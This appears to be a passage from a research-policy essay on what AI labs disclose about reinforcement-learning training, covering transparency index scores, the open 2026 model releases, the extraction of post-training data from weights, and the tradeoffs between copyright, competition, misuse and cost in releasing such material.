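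| Did pretraining cause it? | The RL prompts, graders, code and settings; a checkpoint from before the suspected data, with its optimizer state; the data; matched runs with and without it |

The first package includes the RL prompts because a model may have practised problems very similar to those in the test. It leaves out the pretraining data because, even if Qwen2.5 had already memorized much of MATH-500, the rise in its score during RL was still a real change in behaviour. The pretraining data matters for judging whether that change was better reasoning.

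One pair of checkpoints describes one run. Suppose repeated runs of a recipe differ with a standard deviation of s points, and a researcher compares two recipes with n runs each. The standard error of the difference between their averages is

s × √(2/n)

For a true difference of d points between two recipes to equal two standard errors, each recipe needs 8s²/d² runs, where s is the standard deviation across runs of the same recipe. If s is 3 points, a difference of 5 points requires about three runs of each recipe, and a difference of 2 points requires 18. Nobody outside the labs knows s for a run like R1-Zero's, and some recipes vary far more than this. In one of Mao and colleagues' conditions, a single run out of 16 produced nearly all of the average gain. Three runs are therefore a bare minimum. At DeepSeek's prices, two more runs of R1-Zero would have cost about $404,000, or 7% of the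 cost of training its base model.

To tell when a model changed during training, researchers need checkpoints from before and after the change. Saving a checkpoint every 400 steps would have produced 26 for R1-Zero's run. But DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, between the checkpoints at 8,000 and 8,400, so researchers would also need a checkpoint from step 8,200 to separate changes that came before the doubling from those that came after.

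Answering the question about pretraining requires the most from labs, because researchers need two base models that differ only in the suspected data, such as worked solutions. Outsiders can train both from a checkpoint saved just before the solutions entered the training mixture. They also need the optimizer state (the running averages that the training software keeps for every weight), because restarting without it disturbs training. If the developer can't release the data, it could run the experiment itself and publish both models.

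Most groups would have to do this with small models. If removing the solutions had the same effect at two or three model sizes, it would be reasonable to expect a similar effect in somewhat larger models, though not necessarily at DeepSeek's scale.

### What the transparency indexes found

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, and the average score was about 41. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba, which develops Qwen, scored 26 (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, project results page, 2025). The average was 58 a year earlier, but the researchers also changed the indicators and made several of them stricter, so some of the drop may be due to the new indicators rather than to companies becoming more secretive.

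Developers that released their models' weights didn't always score well. Wan and colleagues found that, among these developers, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. No company adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives the separate scores for DeepSeek-R1. The index team compiled the report from public documents because DeepSeek didn't submit one. DeepSeek earned points for describing R1's training stages, naming its base model and releasing the weights. It earned none for:

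- giving a named third party access to the training data
- describing the data well enough for others to replicate it
- releasing training code
- reporting overlap between training and test data
- explaining how researchers can get free credits for the model, or whether anyone gets special access.

The overlap indicator requires a figure for the overlap that remains on every reported test. DeepSeek described a filter for removing test problems but doesn't give this figure, so its score is low.

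Some of the indicators are too weak for outside study of RL. A developer can earn the point for training code by releasing code that differs from what it used internally. Such code would help others train a similar model, but it wouldn't show whether DeepSeek divided by answer length. None of the 34 indicators on data, compute and methods requires intermediate checkpoints, rollouts or repeated runs, so a company could satisfy all 34 and outsiders still couldn't tell when a behaviour appeared.

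The assessment of R1 in the European Open Source AI Index (OSAI Index) is much the same. The December 2025 entry lists open weights for both the base and the finished model, but no training code and almost no information about the data. The entry incorrectly lists no peer-reviewed paper, although Guo and colleagues had already published one. It also gives the wrong size for the post-training data, 1.5 million examples, which appears to be the figure for DeepSeek-V3's post-training. R1's main SFT round used about 800,000.

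*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026), a newer survey focused on pretraining, applied 24 of the Stanford indicators to 41 entries, each a model or a group of related models. The 27 open-weight entries met an average of 5.19 indicators, and the 14 entries classed as open source or reproducible met an average of 16.07. Part of that gap comes from the method, because the survey grouped models partly by whether their code and data were available.

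Newer releases often disclosed less. DeepSeek's score was 6 for its first three entries, then fell to 5 for V3, 4 for V3.2 and 3 for V4-Flash. Qwen's score fell from 5 to 3, stayed there for Qwen2.5, and returned to 5 with Qwen3. Of the 27 open-weight entries, 23 gave the size of the pretraining data. None released training code or described the data in enough detail to replicate it.

No entry, even among the most open models, met the criteria for overlap with tests or outside access to data. Anyone can download OLMo's data, but it probably missed the access criterion because developers had to name a third party with access. The survey therefore shows what developers write down more reliably than what outsiders can investigate.

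Islam and Zaman used GPT-5.6 for the first round of scoring, then checked every score themselves. The second checker could see the first one's decisions, so they didn't measure how often two people scoring independently would disagree. Their survey also excludes RL, so it can show that outsiders know less about V4's pretraining than about V3's, but not whether DeepSeek has disclosed more or less about its RL.

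### The fully open releases of 2026

Several developers released much more in 2026. In March, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2026) announced Olmo Hybrid, a fully open family of 7B models. It replaces some of a standard transformer's attention layers with another kind of layer, and in controlled comparisons it matched Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU with 49% fewer training tokens. Running the same RL on base models from both families could show whether architecture changes the effects of RL, provided the base models were trained on the same data.

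The chip maker AMD followed with a 16-billion-parameter model. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists checkpoints from pretraining, mid-training, long-context training, SFT, DPO and RL, along with the code and data mixtures. Interconnects AI also reports a new 70B version of Apertus, a fully open Swiss model, trained on 2 trillion more tokens.

*K2-Horizon* describes the largest release. Its developers, at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, published six models of up to 375 billion parameters, with 380 checkpoints, 21.6 terabytes of training data and logs from 58 training runs. For the largest model, they trained five specialists with RL, each directly from the final mid-training checkpoint, then merged the specialists' weights and applied SFT. The merging and SFT make the finished model a poor choice for studying RL, but a single specialist and the mid-training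 checkpoint would make a clean base-RL pair more than half the size of R1-Zero, with public pretraining data. The developers say they released checkpoints from every training stage, which should include the specialists.

That pair would still have a gap in its data. The developers released the pretraining text, but for mid-training and post-training they released only the pipelines that generated the data. Rerunning a pipeline produces similar but not identical text, so a researcher could study what kind of data the model saw but couldn't rule out that a particular test problem was in the original.

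Nvidia has released more RL material than any other large company in this comparison. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) introduced NeMo Gym, a collection of RL environments, and NeMo RL, the training software. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) states that the whole post-training software stack is open under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes RL on 21 environments and 37 datasets, with most of the environments public. The checkpoints listed in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) include the reward model that graded outputs in its RL from human feedback, and the datasets include a collection for SFT and RL.

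This is very useful for running new RL, but less useful for measuring what Nvidia's own RL did. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) lists checkpoints for the bases, the finished models, compressed versions of them and add-ons for faster generation. Lightning went through SFT and then RLVR, but the list doesn't include the SFT model that RL started from. Nvidia also distilled Lightning's base from a larger base model for a trillion tokens, so the larger model's pretraining data may have influenced Lightning as well.

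| Release | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | Olmo 3 RL-Zero 7B | K2-Horizon 375B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact RL starting checkpoint | Yes | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier checkpoints | No | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
| Pretraining data | No | Large datasets | Yes | Yes, with mid-training data as pipelines |
| RL prompts and environments | Described | Most environments, large datasets | Prompts | As pipelines |
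| RL code | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Checkpoints from the RL run | No | Not listed | Yes | Yes |

None of these developers appears to have released repeated RL runs with new seeds. Of the large gaps, this is the easiest to fill, because it requires no new data or legal review.

Fully open releases can also have small gaps that matter. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) traced the word "wait" through RL using the Olmo 3 RL-Zero checkpoints. It couldn't place the final model on its time axis because the model's documentation doesn't give the training step, which was known only to be after step 1,900. RL checkpoints are also scarcer than pretraining ones. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) selected 18 checkpoints of the OLMo 2 7B base from a larger set, but used all seven public checkpoints of the Instruct version, whose last training stage was RL.

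### Recovering post-training data from the weights

Outsiders can sometimes recover part of what a developer withholds. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave finished models only the opening markers of a chat, with no question, and let them continue. Developers introduce these markers mostly in post-training, so the models tended to generate text like their post-training data.

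The researchers tested this on models with public training data so they could check the generated texts against the real training examples. They compared the texts using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and counted a similarity of at least 0.95 as a match. In one case, OLMo 2 13B reproduced a multiple-choice arithmetic question with the same numbers and the same correct option, but different wrong options. The embedding similarity was 0.986, while a character-by-character comparison gave 0.699. The researchers conservatively estimate that character matching would have missed at least 90% of the recoverable data.

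They then trained OLMo 2 7B on about 930,000 extracted examples in place of the original SFT data. Scores on most tests were close to the original model's. The main exception was instruction following, which fell from 66% to 50%.

Extraction also worked after RL, which is more surprising because RL rewards the model's answers and never directly trains it to write the questions. Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B reproduced some of its RL questions word for word, and the probability of writing some questions rose from about 10⁻¹¹ before RL to 10⁻⁵ afterward. To test whether the extracted data was useful, Barbero and colleagues ran RL on Qwen2.5-7B with 57,000 public questions, extracted a new set of the same size from the trained model, and ran RL on the original base model with the new set. The two RL-trained models scored similarly on four mathematics tests.

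The similar score in the last result doesn't show that the extracted questions resembled the originals, because Qwen2.5 models can improve on mathematics tests with very poor training signals, even random rewards. The extracted questions may only have been adequate practice. The researchers also used Gemini 2.5 to remove faulty examples, which may have improved the set.

If a model's RL data is secret, as R1-Zero's is, outsiders would have no originals to check extracted questions against, so they couldn't tell real questions from invented ones or estimate how many were missing. Extraction might show that a topic was probably in the RL data. But it can't replace the prompt list in the minimum package, because failing to extract a test problem is only weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on it.

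### Reasons to withhold, and partial remedies

Developers have plausible reasons to withhold these materials, including copyright, competition, misuse and cost. Partial access might help. A lab could show private material to vetted researchers, answer their queries about it, release it after a delay, or run their RL experiments on an open base.

Copyright concerns apply mainly to pretraining data. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled the copyright case *Bartz v. Anthropic* for $1.5 billion. If a company published its full corpus, rights holders could more easily find their work in it. The nonprofit and the university that developed OLMo and K2-Horizon publish their data anyway, but they may not face the same risks as a company with large revenues.

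Delaying the release of training data does little to solve the copyright problem, because copyright lasts for decades. Answering queries about the data would work better. Researchers could send the Qwen team the MATH-500 problems, and the team could report how many matches each has in the training data without showing any surrounding text. If the team accepted only test problems, rights holders couldn't use the service to search for books.

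Outsiders could only partly check the lab's answers. They could hide 40 extra problems among the test problems: 20 old competition problems so common on the web that any large crawl should contain them, and 20 new ones that no crawl could contain. If the lab concealed a fifth of its matches at random, it would report all 20 common problems as matches only about 1% of the time. A lab that recognized the important problems could still cheat, so an auditor with direct access to the data would be more convincing.

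Copyright is a poor reason for withholding the other releases. It doesn't explain why a lab wouldn't publish RL code, a second run or the step number of a checkpoint, and many RL prompts are questions the lab wrote or generated itself.

Competition is a stronger reason to keep RL data private. Barbero and colleagues describe post-training data as a significant competitive asset. Nvidia's openness isn't a counterexample, because Nvidia sells the processors that others would use for training. But the commercial value of a recipe falls quickly. DeepSeek released R1-Zero in January 2025 and has since replaced that kind of RL stage with specialists and distillation. The questions from that run probably have little commercial value left, but researchers would still learn a great deal from them. Releasing the data after a fixed delay of a year or 18 months would suit this case well. The argument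 for secrecy is weaker still when a model's weights are open, because a competitor can extract much of the useful data from them without needing to know which examples are genuine.

Misuse is the best reason not to release some weights. Base models aren't trained to refuse dangerous requests, and neither are models like R1-Zero, which DeepSeek rewarded only for accuracy and format. According to Wan and colleagues, several companies have said that their models needed safeguards to reduce biological risks to an acceptable level. Publishing an earlier checkpoint of such a model could let people get around those safeguards.

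This argument is weak for labs that already publish their base models. DeepSeek and Qwen would add little risk by releasing mathematics prompts or rollouts. It matters more for OpenAI, which released gpt-oss without a base. Vetted researchers could run safety tests on that base and record its activations on OpenAI's own computers, without taking copies of the weights. Letting them query the training data wouldn't help, because they need to see how the model behaves. Delaying a release helps only if the lab waits until comparable models are public, when one more adds little danger.

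Vetted access can make outside research less credible. If a lab chooses who gets access and can end it, researchers may hesitate to publish unwelcome results, and others can't repeat the work. The Stanford indicator on research credits requires public criteria and a decision within a stated time, which would reduce the pressure on researchers. Others could repeat the work if the lab kept the same checkpoints available to later applicants.

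Storage is the weakest reason for not releasing these materials. If each of K2-Horizon's 380 checkpoints is as large as the final weights of its model, they take up about 64 terabytes, more than 80% of it for the largest model. For R1-Zero, 26 checkpoints at 16 bits per weight would take about 35 terabytes. A complete rollout log would be much smaller, roughly 0.2 terabytes of text even if the 5.3 million answers averaged 10,000 tokens. A lab that finds checkpoints too expensive to host could still publish the log.

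Support is a more serious burden, because very large models are hard to use even when the files are free. In January 2025, ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* called R1-Zero only "nearly" open source, since DeepSeek hadn't published a way to reproduce the weights. It also noted that hardly any company was hosting the model, and ARC Prize relied on two companies that set it up for the tests. At one byte per weight, R1-Zero's weights alone need 671 gigabytes of memory, more than the 640 gigabytes in a standard server with eight 80-gigabyte processors.

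Training such a model is even harder, so hosted RL could help more outsiders than releasing more files would. A lab or cloud company would keep V3-Base loaded, and researchers would submit questions, a grader and settings. At DeepSeek's average cost per step, the first 1,000 steps of an R1-Zero-style run would cost about $19,000, and probably less, because early answers are short. Testing GRPO's division by length with two such runs would cost under $40,000. The host would have to screen the graders, since someone could reward a model for writing malware. It should also let researchers download the checkpoints and rollouts, so others can check the findings after the service closes.
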